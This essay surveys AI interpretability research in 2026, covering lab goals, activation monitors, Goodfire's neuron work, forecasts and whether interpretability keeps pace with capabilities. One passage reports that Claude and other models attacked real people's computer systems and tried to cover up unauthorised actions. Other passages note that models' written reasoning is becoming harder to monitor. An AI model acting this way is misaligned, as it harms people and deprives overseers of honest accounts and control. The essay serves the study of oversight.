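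The first reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability for its current models. The team wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape later models.

The second reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants to develop and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The same trend makes these monitors harder to check, because there is less written reasoning to compare their output with.

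Third, Claude and other models have done things that call for investigation, including attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding the cause often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted, and the team has recently put a lot of work into such cases.

DeepMind and Anthropic reached similar positions for somewhat different reasons. Nanda emphasises that researchers need feedback to know whether they are making progress, while Lindsey emphasises that Anthropic has urgent problems for which other methods are getting worse.

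The team still does basic research on model cognition and on generalization, which is how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. Anthropic's research page lists recent studies of the global workspace and of emotion concepts. These studies describe a model at a higher level than individual features and connections, and a complete account of a network's mechanisms would need much more.

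The table pairs each goal with a test that could show whether it has been met. Most of the tests are suggestions, since only the roadmap and Gao came close to stating one.

| Goal | Deadline | What would show success | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | Detection and false-alarm rates on many models with known problems | Individual finds in audits |
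| Anthropic's roadmap: signal beyond behavioural methods | 1 October 2026 | The same audits with and without interpretability | Regular use in system cards; goal retired |
| Nanda: progress on safety problems through proxy tasks | None | Better results than simpler methods on tasks chosen in advance | Mixed; linear probes beat SAEs on harmful prompts |
| Gao: full understanding of neural networks | None | A model that still performs well when explanations replace its parts | Single neurons, and simple tasks in small sparse models |
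| Lindsey: impact on safety work | Now, or by June 2027 to June 2028 | Monitors in use that catch problems other methods miss | Investigations of recent incidents |

### Goodfire and the new optimism

Goodfire's work on neurons revived hope of a more complete understanding just as Anthropic was moving away from that goal. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes the view of Cammarata, who had earlier left the field pessimistic about its progress, that interpretability may be far more tractable than researchers had assumed, "possibly in the near term". Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter, says that if researchers solved interpretability, they could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating, explain strange behaviour precisely, and watch models for deception while people use them. Neither he nor Cammarata gives a date, and Ball stresses that Cammarata may be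 wrong.

The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire in recent months, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On 16 November OpenAI signed Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

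This arrangement could supply evidence that outsiders have lacked. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's studies but regrets that nobody can tell whether the techniques work on laboratories' models with undisclosed architectures. Researchers working inside OpenAI could find out, but whether the public learns the answer depends on what they may publish. Apollo has announced two public reports on its own assessment. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material from them but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. A company that has discussed selling itself to OpenAI has an obvious conflict of interest when it assesses OpenAI's models, so independent replication would matter more than usual.

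*I Can See Everything*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the essay as an important update about how language models work, but not as evidence that researchers will soon solve interpretability. An OpenAI employee quoted in the post had hoped that it would turn alignment into a "normal science". Neel Nanda's doubts about Goodfire's loose definition of a single-meaning neuron also support caution.

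Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early successes with dictionaries in 2023 brought tens of millions of dollars into the field, but enthusiasm had faded by 2024 and 2025. Methods that worked on very simple models failed on real ones, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Goodfire's claims could fail in the same three ways. The second is probably the easiest to check, since other groups could label the same neurons in an open model and compare their labels.

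### Forecasts

Published estimates of when interpretability will be ready are hard to compare. Amodei's bet on a "brain scan" for models implies a date between 2030 and 2035. Longterm Wiki estimates that interpretability is 3 to 7 years from use in safety-critical settings, or roughly 2029 to 2033 if counted from 2026. It also estimates that researchers understand less than 5% of a frontier model's computation. Its summary gives no derivation for either estimate and no measure for the second.

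Neither forecast defines its endpoint precisely enough for two people to bet on it. A better question for a forecasting platform would be whether auditors using a named method will, by a given date, find at least 15 of 20 planted defects in models they have not seen before.

### Is interpretability keeping up with AI?

In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers. If that happens, the systems that interpretability is supposed to check by 2027 will be considerably more capable than those available to Amodei when he set the target.

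The Russian news report *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026) describes a recent METR estimate that Anthropic's capabilities growth nearly doubled in speed over the past year, and that much of the speedup came from the company using its own models. Anthropic withheld most of the material behind the estimate as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check it. If it is right, the next 6 to 18 months could bring almost as much progress as 12 to 36 months would have at the earlier pace. A monitor that Lindsey's team builds for today's models may have to work on very different ones by the time it is ready.

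Interpretability has no comparable measure of speed. The size of the largest model with a dictionary is a poor substitute, because the dictionaries for the largest models cover only one layer. Methods that describe activations without tracing the computation behind them have progressed fastest. Researchers used activation explainers on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, while the published attribution graphs for production models are mostly of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

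Developers could give researchers more time. According to the same report, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei also proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to speed up work on its successors. For now, Anthropic is ready to try only a two-week delay.

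In a two-week delay, ten people working 80 hours each could study roughly 270 prompts, at three hours per attribution graph. If a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, as in the Haiku study, that would be about 67 prompts. A pause of 60 to 90 days would allow between 1,100 and 1,700 prompts. Even the larger number is tiny compared with the range of situations in which a deployed model is used, although researchers could choose the prompts that worry them most. Training an activation explainer can take less than two days, so it fits into these periods more easily.

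AI systems could also speed up interpretability. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", with many agents proposing and testing explanations at once. In Khan and colleagues' tests, agents failed most often at designing and running experiments. Capability researchers can use the same agents, and they can usually check on a benchmark whether a change worked. Interpretability researchers often have no such score for an explanation, so they may gain less from automation until they have one.
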